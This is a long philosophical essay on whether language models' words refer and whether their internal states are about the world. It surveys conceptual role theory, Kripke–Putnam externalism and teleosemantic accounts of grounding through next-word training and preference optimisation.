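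Piantadosi and Hill suggest that training could adjust a neural network until its internal states imitate a logical system in this way. Piantadosi had already written a program that learned such encodings for logic, numbers, family trees and other structures, starting from very simple operations. He complains that supporters of conceptual role theory had never built a working version and so left it vague what a role is, and his program provides one. It shows that a learner can acquire logical roles without starting from logic, but not that next-word prediction leads a language model to do the same.

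A problem appears if we write the truth table for AND with meaningless symbols, using X and Y for the two values and # for the operation.

| Rule | If X is true and Y is false | If X is false and Y is true |
|---|---|---|
| X # X = X | true and true is true | false or false is false |
| X # Y = Y | true and false is false | false or true is true |
| Y # X = Y | false and true is false | true or false is true |
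| Y # Y = Y | false and false is false | true or true is true |

The rules in the first column are the same throughout, but # means AND on one reading and OR on the other. Block's *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* describes a circuit with this property. Its output is 4 volts if both inputs are 4 volts, and 7 volts otherwise. It is an AND gate if we take 4 volts to stand for 1, and an OR gate if we take 4 volts to stand for 0. Adding a symbol for NOT would not distinguish the two readings, because NOT exchanges the two values on both.

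As Piantadosi says, AND and OR differ in how they interact with TRUE and FALSE, but this difference tells us which symbol is AND and which is OR only if something else distinguishes TRUE from FALSE. The usual formulation of the theory appeals to what a thinker accepts. In *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, David Chalmers says that a mental symbol stands for conjunction if accepting P and accepting Q leads to accepting "P AND Q", and accepting "P AND Q" leads to accepting each part. OR fails this test, since someone can accept that it is cold or wet without accepting that it is wet.

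This works as long as accepting a sentence is distinct from rejecting it. If we replaced "accept" with "reject" throughout, the same rules would describe OR, because anyone who rejects "P or Q" has to reject both P and Q. In people, the two differ in how they affect action, so someone who accepts that a bus is coming steps out of the road. Text shows a related asymmetry, since people mostly write sentences to assert them, but a learner with only the text would see the same pattern if the writers were denying every sentence. A base model only continues text, so it is unclear what in it would count as acceptance.

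The problem may not extend to every word, because extra relations often rule out alternative readings. *Computers, meaning, and consciousness* describes a computation that we can interpret as either addition or multiplication. On a slide rule, for example, joining two lengths adds the lengths and multiplies the numbers printed beside them. Fewer interpretations would fit a system that had both operations and related them in the usual way. Piantadosi and Hill can hope that a whole language is more like that system than like a single truth table.

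### Whether two thinkers could share a meaning

Counting more relations creates a problem, which Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore developed into the best-known objection to the theory. Suppose you would conclude from "That is a tiger" that the animal is dangerous, and I would not. If every inference counts towards a word's role, we mean different things by "tiger". Since no two people agree about everything, no two people would share any meanings, and each of us would change the meaning of our words whenever we learned something. It would then be hard to explain how people communicate with each other, let alone with a language model.

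One response is to count only some inferences, such as those that hold by definition. Philosophers since W. V. Quine have argued about whether these can be separated in a principled way from inferences that rest on ordinary beliefs. Even if they can, Block points out that the definitional inferences may be too few to distinguish one word from another. Without inferences such as the one from "cat" to "can probably purr", he says, "cat" would have the same role as "dog".

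Block prefers to speak of degrees of similarity between meanings, rather than treating them as either the same or different. Fodor and Lepore reply that any two things are similar in some respect. To say that your meaning is close to mine, we need a common set of dimensions for comparing them, and choosing those dimensions raises the original problem again.

Language models let us apply measurements to this old argument. In *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024) argue that what matters in an embedding space is the distance between words. Rotating the space changes the coordinates but not those distances. We can therefore compare two models, even ones with different numbers of dimensions, by checking whether a word has the same nearest neighbours in both.

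They tried this on models they built. They made one by counting which words occur within ten places of each other in Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, about 522,000 words long. The words most similar to "know" included "understand" and "think". They then added a Hemingway story of just under 1,500 words to see how much this would change which words were most similar. They also trained a word2vec model on Wikipedia and the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. They found that new text alters the relations between words, but that a word resists change roughly in proportion to how often and consistently people use it.

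This is a good answer to the claim that a small change must upset everything. It is a weaker answer to the worry about thinkers, because words with similar neighbours can play different roles in reasoning. "Hot" and "cold" occur in much the same contexts, so models of this kind tend to place them close together, yet concluding that the soup is hot rules out its being cold. If we could measure similarity of roles as well, we could say to what degree a language model means what we mean by "tiger". That would fit Piantadosi and Hill's expectation that models will come closer to people as the models' concepts get richer.

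### "And" and "dog"

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, accept that the meaning of "and" may consist entirely in the inferences it supports. They allow that if a model learned those inferences from text, its representation of "and" might be as meaningful as such a representation can be. But "dog", unlike "and", stands for something in the world. Connecting "dog" to "pet" and "furry" links representations to each other but doesn't explain what connects any of them to dogs. They conclude that conceptual roles can account for only "a very small and special subset" of what people and machines represent.

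Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that even "and" means nothing when a language model produces it. They grant for the sake of argument that the model's use of the word follows the right rules, but they think meaning requires certain intentions.

Piantadosi and Hill would answer that much of what we understand by "dog" is that dogs are animals, that people keep them as pets and that they may bite, and that a text-only model can learn all of this. This is a fair reply if the question is whether the model's word has any meaning, but it doesn't tell us what makes the word about dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière want to explain what connects a representation to the world, so relations among representations are unlikely to satisfy them.

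The line between logical words and the rest is also less sharp than this exchange suggests. The truth table showed that even AND can have two readings that fit the same relations. "Larger" has a similar problem. If A is larger than B and B is larger than C, then A is larger than C, but the same holds for "smaller". Other words help tell them apart, since people say that elephants are larger than mice. Someone could restore the ambiguity by exchanging "elephant" and "mouse" too, but would then have to account for what people say about trunks, cheese and many other things. The best hope for extending the theory to "dog" is that a language has so many relations between words that no such exchange would preserve them all. Even then, a word's unique pattern of relations would have to be enough to make the word about the things that fit that pattern.

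### Two factors

Some defenders of conceptual roles accept that roles alone don't fix reference. Suppose you and Block are each standing in a road and think, "I am in danger of being run over." The thought has the same role in both of you and makes you both jump, but yours is about you and his is about him. If Block had forgotten his name, the thought "Ned Block is in danger of being run over" would be about the same man but would not make him jump. Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, an imaginary planet with a different liquid in place of water, extends the point about reference from "I" to words like "water".

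Block therefore defends a *two-factor theory*. One factor is the conceptual role inside the head, which explains what people infer and do. The other is a relation to the world, which determines what their words refer to and whether their sentences are true. "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" share the second factor, because they are about the same man, but differ in the first. Gilbert Harman prefers a single factor, a conceptual role that extends beyond the body to the things a person sees and handles. Block suspects that the difference is only verbal, because the part of Harman's role that lies inside the body is the same as Block's first factor.

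Fodor and Lepore ask what holds the two factors together. They see nothing to stop a sentence from having the role of "Water is greenish" while being true only if 3 is a prime number. Block answers that anyone who believes in both inferences and truth conditions faces this question, whether or not they call them two factors of meaning. He also thinks the factors are connected, because a word's role determines how it refers. If we found out that Moses did none of the things described in the Bible, we would say that he had not done them, not that he never existed. Block takes this to show that we use the name for the person at the start of its history, whatever he did, and who that was depends on facts outside our heads.

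Fodor also accused Block of a "fallacy of subtraction", since taking away a meaning's relation to the world might leave nothing that counts as meaning. Block didn't mind if people called the remainder a determinant of meaning instead. There is a similar disagreement about language models. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues against Piantadosi and Hill that human conceptual roles rest on bodily experience and on shared standards for using words, so a model that reproduced the pattern would have only a shadow of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill regard the same pattern as part of meaning. Both sides can accept a two-factor description in which a text-only model has some of the first factor, conceptual role, and possibly none of the second, relation to the world.

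Whether a language model has any of the second factor affects how far the theory supports the claim that its words have meaning. Fodor once mocked a computer-based version of conceptual role theory by supposing that "Napoleon won at Waterloo" meant an instruction to look for that sentence in the New York Public Library. The search would only ever turn up more words. Block could reply that a person's word "Napoleon" also has a causal connection to Napoleon, which the second factor covers. The same reply works for a language model only if something connects its words to Napoleon too. The people who wrote its training text may already have made that connection.

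## The case that a model's words inherit reference from human speakers

*Externalism* is the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on history and surroundings outside the speaker's head. Nobody alive today has met Napoleon. On this view, our word "Napoleon" still refers to him because we heard or read about him from others, in a chain that goes back to people who knew him. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that the same kind of history may connect a language model's words to the world, even if the model learned them from text alone.

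### Referring to things one knows little about

According to an older theory of names, a speaker associates a description with each name, and the name refers to whatever fits that description. Saul Kripke argued against this theory in *Naming and Necessity*. Someone who has overheard people mention Richard Feynman may know only that he is a famous physicist. That description fits many people, including Murray Gell-Mann, but the speaker still refers to Feynman when using his name.

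Kripke's alternative has two parts, which Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, calls reference-fixing and reference-transmission. Feynman's parents fixed the reference by naming their baby. They used the name with friends, who used it with others, and it spread "from link to link as if by a chain". A speaker at the end of the chain can refer to Feynman without remembering where the name came from. Kripke thought words like "gold" work much as names do. We can imagine someone pointing at some samples and declaring that "gold" will mean the substance that nearly all of them consist of. Later speakers can learn the word without knowing any chemistry. Kripke admitted that this was only a sketch of a theory, and real words rarely begin with such a clear act of naming.

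On Hilary Putnam's imaginary planet Twin Earth, the liquid in the rivers and taps seems just like water but is a different compound, XYZ. Before anyone knew the chemistry, a speaker on Earth and a speaker on Twin Earth would both have thought of "water" as the clear liquid that falls as rain and that people drink. Yet the first speaker's word would have referred to H₂O and the second's to XYZ. We can truly say that Twin Earth has no water. Our word also kept its meaning when chemists analysed the liquid, because they discovered that water is H₂O. Since the two speakers' beliefs and inferences match, the difference in reference must come from the liquid that each community has been using the word for.

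Reference can also depend on other people who are alive now. Many English speakers cannot tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", the statement is false, so that person's word "beech" must refer to beeches. Putnam explains this by *deference*. Ordinary speakers defer to experts, so their word "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

Some things that look like sentences have no such history. In an example that Mandelkern and Linzen adapt from Putnam, you are at a picnic and notice that ants have left a trail in the sand that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment your friend Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same words. Kurt Gödel proved this, so Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, while the ants haven't said anything about anyone. Mandelkern and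 Linzen ask whether a language model's sentences are more like Luke's text or the ants' trail.

### From Luke to a language model

Suppose Luke first hears of Peano from an article whose only sentence is the false claim that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic in 1931, and Luke repeats the claim in a text. His only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel, so if names referred to whatever fits the speaker's description, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his text would be true. But his text is false, so his word refers to Peano. Luke might also infer that people at the time called the man "Peano". Even if that were false because both men went by other names during their lives, his text would still be about Peano.

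Luke's word, then, connects to Peano through its history. He got it from an article, whose writer got it from other people, and so on back to Peano himself.

Now suppose that developers train a language model on the same article, and it produces the same sentence. The model has had no contact with Peano and has no information that would distinguish him from Gödel, but the same is true of Luke. A sceptic might object that the model received only strings of letters, which don't determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen agree that they don't, but these strings came from people who were using them to refer, and they have that history whether or not the model can detect it.

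Mandelkern and Linzen do not need to refute Bender and Koller's argument that a system cannot learn the relation between words and the world from text that doesn't contain it. Mandelkern and Linzen claim only that a model's words may refer to things in the world, and a speaker can use a word that refers without having learned how the word is related to its referent.

They think the remaining question is whether the model belongs to the community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. They consider this a hard question, and their main evidence that it does is that systems such as ChatGPT use language with us in ordinary ways. This evidence is stronger for chatbots than for base models.

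Membership might also require a speaker to draw some of the usual inferences, for example from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". Mandelkern and Linzen see no obstacle here, because language models are best at learning relations between words. They leave open whether membership also requires some intention to use words as others do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think deference cannot replace such an intention.

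Mandelkern and Linzen end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it competently and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". They expect most people would accept that Izzy has joined our speech community and has said something about Peano. If so, being cut off from the world doesn't by itself prevent somebody's words from referring to it.

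They claim only to have refuted a popular argument that language models' words don't refer, not to have shown that the words do. They also set aside whether the model itself refers to anything, as a speaker does. Kripke showed that a speaker can refer to one thing while the speaker's word refers to another. If I see Smith in the distance, mistake him for Jones and say "Jones is raking the leaves", the name refers to Jones, but I am referring to Smith.

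### Which systems, and which words

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), had already applied externalism to AI, although not to language models. Their running example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that rates how risky it is to lend to someone. People label the training cases "high risk" or "low risk", and an algorithm adjusts the program until its ratings agree with the labels. On an externalist view, facts about how the program was made can help determine what its outputs mean.

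Cappelen and Dever, however, think philosophers have fitted their externalist theories too closely to human beings. They propose anthropocentric abstraction, which means removing the features peculiar to human communication and looking for a more general pattern that other systems could share. In their chapter on names, they doubt that Kripke's theory works well when some of the information in SmartCredit's network is wrong about the person we take its output to be about. They suggest instead a theory based on mental files, each a store of information that a thinker keeps about one individual. Mandelkern and Linzen think the standard theories can apply to language models with little change.

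Koch looks more closely at what passes reference along, to try to show how a model's words could inherit it. Kripke added a condition to his chain because someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has started a new use of the name. Something must therefore keep later uses of a name continuous with earlier ones. In people an intention may do this, but Koch argues that in a language model training does it by pushing the model to use words as the writers of its training text did.

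Kripke's theory has difficulty with names that change reference by accident. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, but through a misunderstanding it came to name the island. Gareth Evans proposed that a name refers to the main source of the information people associate with it, which for "Madagascar" is now the island. Koch thinks a version of this theory would also suit language models. A model's counterpart to that information would be what it has stored about the words that occur around the name. What it has stored came from the training text, so the name would refer to the main source of what the writers believed. Koch also extends the argument from names to words such as "tiger", "electron" and "money", which people can introduce through examples and then pass on.

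Mitchell Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls Koch's approach needlessly controversial. He doubts that models use words in "just the same way" as people, since a text-only model can't look at a beach ball and describe it as red. In his reply, *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch points out that on a causal theory a speaker need not be able to recognise what a name refers to. Green proposes instead that a system's words keep their usual meaning as long as it produces them in a way that is sensitive to grammar, which models plainly do. Koch objects that grammar is too general to connect a name to its bearer. If he made up the name "Buguhajorishka" and someone happened to have it, he would not have referred to that person. Green could answer that a name Koch has just made up has no usual meaning to keep. But that answer assumes that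 "Peano" already has a bearer, and Kripke wanted to explain how names are connected to their bearers.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* takes a middle position. It denies that a language model's use of a name is connected to the human chain at all, but allows that the model's outputs have a derivative kind of reference, which depends on the intentions behind the system's design.

Patrick Butlin agrees that a system can share our concepts without perceiving anything. A medical chatbot that has never had a headache could still use "headache" to refer to the same thing its patients and their doctors do. But he excludes base models, because he holds that what a system represents depends on its function, and a base model's only function is to continue text.

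Søgaard thinks Butlin's view leads to absurdity. If a base model were already so good at conversation that further training on dialogue changed none of its weights, the base model and the resulting chatbot would be identical, yet on Butlin's view only the chatbot would understand. If people then copied both models, whether a copy understood would depend on which model it came from.

This is less of a problem for an externalist than Søgaard supposes, because identical things can differ in their origins. Luke's text and the ants' trail could have exactly the same shape, and a perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery. The troubling feature of the example is that the extra training had no effect. Butlin could say that training which changes nothing creates no new connection to the world, so neither model understands. Søgaard considers a similar reply and objects that a change to the hundredth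 decimal place of one weight could then separate a model that understands from one that does not. That would be strange if the boundary had to be sharp, but few boundaries of this kind are, just as nobody can say exactly how much practice turns a learner into a speaker of French.

### Whether words refer at all

In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy (2024) reply to Mandelkern and Linzen. They agree that it matters a good deal whether a model's words refer. If a model writes a biography of Peano and the name refers to nobody, the text itself is neither true nor false until readers interpret it. But they are *internalists*, who explain meaning by what goes on in people's minds, and they think externalism covers only a narrow class of words. They say that tracing the history of "democracy" or "love" leads to people's concepts, not to an object. "Here" usually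 refers to the speaker's location, and it is unclear where a language model is.

Koch's extension to words like "money" shows that names and words for natural substances are not the only words that can inherit reference. The extension doesn't cover "here" or "and", so the history of words could explain at most part of what a model's sentences mean. This limits what follows from Mandelkern and Linzen's argument, but it is not much of an objection to them, since their argument is about reference.

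Baggio and Murphy also object that language models operate on tokens, not words. GPT-4 receives "motionlessness" as "motion" and "lessness", and "lessness" is not the kind of thing that speakers have passed on to one another. This objection seems less serious. Luke reads "Peano" as a row of letters, and the name he puts together from them has a history that leads to Peano even though none of the letters does.

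Baggio and Murphy also reject the notion of reference that the whole argument uses. Following the philosopher P. F. Strawson, they hold that people refer to things by using words, rather than words referring by themselves. The ants' trail and Luke's text look the same to a reader. We treat them differently because we suppose that Luke meant something, and we could be wrong, since a virus on the phone might have produced the message. But this shows only that we can be mistaken about where a message came from. If we learned that a virus had thrown the letters together at random, we would conclude that nobody had said anything about Peano, which is what we should expect if the origin of the words matters.

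Another of Baggio and Murphy's examples fits externalism well. They imagine a language model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happen to spell English sentences, which becomes as fluent as a model trained on Wikipedia. They think it obvious that nothing philosophical would follow. Mandelkern and Linzen can agree, because no one ever used those trails to refer to anything, so the model has no reference to inherit. On Mandelkern and Linzen's view, both models could produce the same sentence containing the name "Peano", but only the Wikipedia model's sentence would be about him. Baggio and Murphy need some other explanation of the difference, because on their account neither model has the mental structures that reference requires.

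They end with a compromise, suggesting that an AI-written summary of physics papers can be *about* electrons even though neither the system nor its words refer to electrons, and that readers can then judge whether what it says about electrons is plausible. This is much of what Mandelkern and Linzen wanted from reference. The remaining disagreement is largely over whether to use the word "refer" for a connection that doesn't pass through a speaker's mind.

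### Reference without competence

Søgaard's main objection to inherited reference is that even a model whose training failed would have it. Such a model has the same causal connection to its training text as a successful one, even if it has learned only that a capital letter often follows a full stop. He also describes two models that complete "Benny slams the" with "door". The first relies on the connection between "slams" and "door", while the second has mistakenly connected "door" with "Benny". If this was the only slammed door in the training text, the word has the same history for both models, and externalism gives us no reason to say that the first understands it better.

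Mandelkern and Linzen can accept all of this, because what a word refers to and how well its user understands it are separate questions. Luke, for example, refers to Peano despite understanding almost nothing about him. They could also deny that a model that has learned only about capital letters belongs to any speech community, but they would then have to say how much competence membership requires.

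However, if reference requires so little of Luke, the fact that a model's words refer is poor evidence that the model has learned anything. A printed encyclopedia contains thousands of words that refer, yet it has learned nothing. Externalism may therefore explain how a model's sentences can be about the world without explaining much about what the model has learned from next-word training.

Søgaard also argues that a purely externalist account of language models must be incomplete, because a finished model depends partly on its random starting weights. Training improves a network in small steps until it settles on a nearby solution, so different starting weights can lead to different models. Neither the text nor the history of its words determines those weights, so outside causes do not fully determine the finished model.

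He considers the reply that models with different starting weights often end up representing words in similar ways, so the differences may not matter. But some effects of the starting weights are large. He cites an experiment that estimated how much each training example influenced a model. The estimates for two models that differed only in their random starting weights were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 2 to 4%.

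This is a good reason not to explain everything about a model by its history, but externalists about reference never proposed to explain everything that way. People's brains also differ, partly by chance. Two students who read the same article about Peano may remember it differently and draw different conclusions, yet both can use his name to refer to him.

### Inheriting meaning and having it

Luciano Floridi, Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé agree that people have already given meaning to the text that models learn from, but they draw the opposite conclusion, that "inheritance is not possession". *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) compares how a person and a language model get from a question to claims about the world. The person can consult texts and also has direct experience of the world, while the model has only texts, and a human reader has to interpret its output.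 They conclude that language models get around Harnad's symbol grounding problem, without solving it, by relying on connections to the world that people have made through perception, action and holding each other to account.

They illustrate this with the sentence "Paris is the capital of France". They think a model learns that people write this sentence in certain contexts, not that Paris is the capital of France. A person can understand the sentence "Snow is white" as a claim about snow and check it against snow. They argue that a model only rearranges words and never connects them to the things they describe.

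They also propose a standard for when a model's answer is reliable. For a person in a situation h, let P_human(h) be the set of claims that a well-informed person could draw from reliable texts, and let P_AI(h) be the set of claims that a reader takes from the model's answer. The answer is sound if every claim in it is also in the human set, or P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h). Any claim outside the human set is a hallucination. They consider hallucinations inevitable because a model without its own access to the world cannot distinguish a likely sentence, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", from an unlikely one that its training or prompt has made probable, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin".

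Luke is in a similar position. He can't check what he read about Peano, so he repeats a falsehood. Kripke's and Putnam's examples suggest that people ordinarily use words this way, and that nearly all of us have inherited the reference of "Napoleon". "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin" is false only if it is about the Eiffel Tower and Berlin. Floridi and his co-authors say that the reader supplies that connection. But Luke's text would be false even if nobody read it, so they need a reason to treat the model's sentence differently.

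One possible difference between a model and these speakers is how much the model inherits. Luke has never come across Peano, but he has seen people and books, and he has worked through proofs in his logic class. A text-only model has to inherit the reference of every word it uses. The Feynman and elm examples don't show that this is possible, because the speakers in them all have some experience of the world. Izzy is the only example that tests it, and the test is not ideal because he asks to be let out. We naturally take him to have wants and thoughts, which may be why we are so ready to count him as one of us.

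Floridi and his co-authors don't think a camera would be enough either. They argue that a digital image is another representation made by people, and that a robot's sensors also deliver data rather than experience. Human vision depends on signals too, carried by the optic nerve, so the difference they have in mind must be the experience itself. Like Searle, they therefore require something that no additional input would provide. Someone who thinks that reference depends on a word's history does not have to require experience.

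Critics who say that a model's words borrow their reference from human speakers make the same charge about its internal states. Even if some of those states track features of the world, they argue, the model has this only second-hand, from the people who wrote the text. The history of words can't settle whether these critics are right, because the word "Paris" would have the same history whatever was going on inside the network.

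## The case that training can make internal states about the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that a text-only model gets all its information from people, but they deny that this stops its internal states from being about the world. They point out that most people's thoughts about enriched uranium also depend on other people, yet are still about uranium.

Their *vector grounding problem* is a version of Harnad's symbol grounding problem. The problem is to explain how the vectors, or lists of numbers, that a neural network computes as it processes text could mean anything apart from our interpretation of them. They argue that some of these vectors can be about things outside language even if the model has never received an image. They don't claim that such a model understands anything, and they point out that brain cells can represent edges without knowing anything about edges.

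### Five kinds of grounding

Researchers use the word "grounding" for several different relations, of which Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | a representation and what it is about | "dog" and dogs |
| Sensorimotor | a word and representations from perception or movement | "dog" and a stored image of a dog |
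| Relational | a word and other words | "dog" and "pet" or "furry" |
| Communicative | one speaker's use of a word and another's | two people making sure they use "dog" for the same concept |
| Epistemic | a word and a store of facts | "dog" and a database entry about dogs |

They argue that only referential grounding connects representations to the world rather than to more representations. A stored image of a dog is itself a representation, so linking the word "dog" to it doesn't explain what makes the image about a dog. Linking words to other words has the same problem as Harnad's dictionary, where each definition leads only to more words. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, diagnosed blood infections by consulting a list of rules, but something has to make those rules about infections. Two speakers can settle on a shared meaning only if their thoughts are already about something.

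This narrows the problem but doesn't solve it, because they define referential grounding as whatever connects a representation to the world. It is also a little unfair to Harnad, whose remedy starts with light from a real horse reaching the eye. They could reply that contact with the world isn't enough for representation, since light from the horse also reaches a puddle, and the puddle doesn't represent the horse.

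### Information, use and function

Coelho Mollo and Millière look to teleosemantics for the missing ingredients. Teleosemantics is a family of theories that Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander, Nicholas Shea and others developed to explain how states of an animal's brain can be about things.

The theories start from the idea that one thing can carry information about another. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes smoke, so the two tend to occur together. But every effect carries information about its cause in this sense. Tree rings, for example, carry information about a tree's age without being thoughts about it. A system must therefore also *use* the information, as a person uses smoke to find a fire.

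Information and use still don't explain how a representation can be wrong. Some cells in the primary visual cortex respond to edges in front of the eyes, and later stages of vision use their activity to guide behaviour. These cells can also respond when there is no edge, as in the Kanizsa illusion, where three discs with missing wedges make us see the outline of a triangle that isn't drawn. If the cells represented whatever makes them respond, they would represent "an edge or a Kanizsa figure" and could never be mistaken. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) cites Fodor for the general point that causes alone cannot determine what a state represents.

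Teleosemantics explains error in terms of *function*. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because only the pumping helped past animals survive and so explains why animals still have hearts. A heart that can't pump is therefore defective, even though nobody designed it. Edge-detecting cells likewise persisted because their response to real edges helped animals see. Their function is to respond to edges, so a response without an edge is an error. Learning can establish functions as natural selection does, because it keeps whatever leads to success within an individual's lifetime. The case for language models depends on extending the account from natural selection to learning.

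Supporters of these theories disagree about how to determine what a state represents. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, including pellets that an experimenter throws past it. Millikan would say that the frog's state represents food, because only food explains why snapping helped frogs survive, so the frog is wrong about the pellet. Neander would say that it represents a small, dark, moving thing, so the frog is right. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard such worries as misguided once we treat the theories as scientific explanations. But a similar question arises for a language model, since a state that helps it write about Paris might represent the city or the contexts in which people write "Paris".

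### How training could supply a function

Coelho Mollo and Millière think a text-only model easily meets the requirement about information. People write about the world they live in, and even their word order can reflect it. For example, "Veni, vidi, vici" lists Caesar's actions in the order he performed them. The internal states a model develops by training on such text can therefore carry information about the world, though only indirectly.

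It is harder to show that training gives a model a function involving the world, because the model's *proximate* function is to predict the next token, and success at that depends only on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model may also have *ultimate* functions, which it performs by predicting tokens, much as a heart moves blood by contracting. Describing the world accurately could be one of them.

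Their main argument concerns post-training. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more truthful one. Direct preference optimisation, a common method, gives each pair a penalty of −ln σ(β(d₁ − d₂)). Here d₁ is the change in the preferred answer's log-probability since this training began, d₂ is the same for the rejected answer, β is a fixed positive number, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). For a question about Australia's capital, the judges would prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney". At first both changes are zero, so the penalty is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of "Canberra" by 1 and lowers that of "Sydney" by 1, the penalty falls to about 0.31 when β is 0.5.

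States that carry information about which city is Australia's capital help to lower this penalty, so training keeps and strengthens them. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states acquire the function of tracking this fact. The model can still get such facts wrong, just as the visual cortex can respond to an edge that isn't there. *Are language models rational?* (2024) goes further and argues that post-training for truthfulness can turn a model's representations into beliefs. On that view, a base model might represent the world without believing anything about it.

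Grindrod objects in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) that post-training is too marginal to determine whether a model has meaning, since it isn't why today's models are so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness and meaning are separate matters, because quite simple animals have states that are about things. They could now also dispute Grindrod's premise, since they observe in a 2026 blog post that fine-tuning has become more and more central to what models can do.

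Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that next-word training may be enough by itself to make internal states about the world in some domains. There are far more ways to write about a situation than there are situations, so a network can often predict text while storing less information if it keeps track of the situation. For example, a hundred cities make 4,950 pairs, and people can say which city in each pair lies further north in many ways, but a network that stored just 100 latitudes could work out every answer. If training favours states that encode the latitudes, those states might acquire the function of tracking them. Their best example is a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, which came to track the pieces on the board. They expect this only in limited domains, because ordinary text is much messier than a game.

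They also suggest that examples in a prompt can give a model a task about the world, such as matching colour words to numerical colour coordinates, and that the model then selects suitable states as it runs. This stretches the idea of selection, since the weights don't change and the states last only while the model processes that text.

### When text and truth come apart

One objection is that next-word training rewards a model only for predicting text, so its states can only be about text. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, concludes that a base model's states represent statistics about which words occur together. Søgaard grants that predicting words is in a sense a model's function, but replies that the structure of its representations serves this function directly. He also finds "function" ambiguous here, because engineers train models to predict tokens, but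 people then choose which models to keep based on their abilities.

Cases where text and truth diverge help separate these possibilities. Many people have written that Einstein failed mathematics at school, which he didn't. When a text repeats the myth, a base model gets a smaller penalty for predicting the myth than for predicting the truth, so training favours states that track what people write about Einstein. This conflict doesn't arise in records of Othello games if every move is legal, which may be why the argument is most convincing there. But a model that has to predict both accurate and mistaken writers could do well by tracking the facts and, separately, who gets them wrong. We would have to examine a model's internal states to find out whether it does this, because the training objective allows either.

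### What raters pass on

Post-training for factual accuracy may not avoid the problem, because the facts affect the penalty only through a judge's choice of the better answer. A well-informed judge would reject the myth about Einstein, but the formula for the penalty contains nothing about Einstein or Australia. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* therefore argues that post-training redirects a model's states towards human beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) adds that people can alter the training text and the ratings as they like, so nothing guarantees that the facts will continue to constrain the model.

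Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, contrasts the model with the frog. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so it suffers when its own internal state is wrong. Raters decide whether a language model succeeds or fails, and Cojocariu argues that the model only borrows their connection to the world. The frog's state also depends on the fly from moment to moment, whereas fire has affected a text-only model only through what people wrote. Cojocariu imagines settlers on Mars who have brought a language model from Earth. The settlers soon use "outside" differently, but the model still suggests stepping outside for fresh air.

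The Mars example shows that the model is out of date. A settler who had read only books from Earth might make the same mistake while still thinking about going outside. Training can also produce states about the world when it relies on someone else's judgement. A handler rewards a sniffer dog for finding explosives, which are of no use to the dog, and the resulting state still seems to be about explosives or their smell. But the dog can smell them, and a text-only model has no such access to anything it writes about.

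The objection about beliefs is harder to answer. In the early 1900s a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. His owner rewarded correct answers, but Hans had learned to watch for small movements people made when he reached the right number. He usually failed if the questioner didn't know the answer. Rewards for true answers had produced a state that tracked the questioner. A comparable test for a language model would use questions on which its raters were confidently wrong. If the model repeated their mistakes even though its other training supported the correct answers, that would suggest its states track what raters think.

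In some areas, developers can reward a model for writing code that passes tests or proofs that a program can check, rather than relying on opinion. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, this could give the model's states functions that depend on what a program does or whether a proof is valid, but it would not give them functions that depend on facts about dogs or rivers.

### Identical models with different histories

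Søgaard also directs his objection to Butlin, about a base model and an identical chatbot, at Coelho Mollo and Millière. The objection applies to any theory on which history helps to determine meaning. He adds a case in which two companies start with copies of the same model. One trains its copy to be non-sexist, the other trains its copy to be socialist, and by chance the two copies end up with the same weights. He asks whether identical output from the two would mean different things.

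Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that identical models can differ in this way. They adapt the story of Swampman, a perfect duplicate of a man that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. In their version, the random starting weights of an untrained network happen to match those of a trained chatbot. They say that the network's states represent nothing, because no training has given them a function that would make some outputs correct and others mistaken. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Shea also accepts that Swampman would have no settled content at first. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that even brief further training would begin to give the network's states content.

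They also consider a base model whose weights happen to match those of a chatbot that has been through post-training. The base model would have whatever reference next-word training can provide, but it would lack any that the chatbot gained from post-training. Søgaard based his criticism on their 2023 version and classed them with those who think chatbots can refer but base models cannot. Their later argument about next-word training makes the contrast between the two models less stark, since both could refer to some things.

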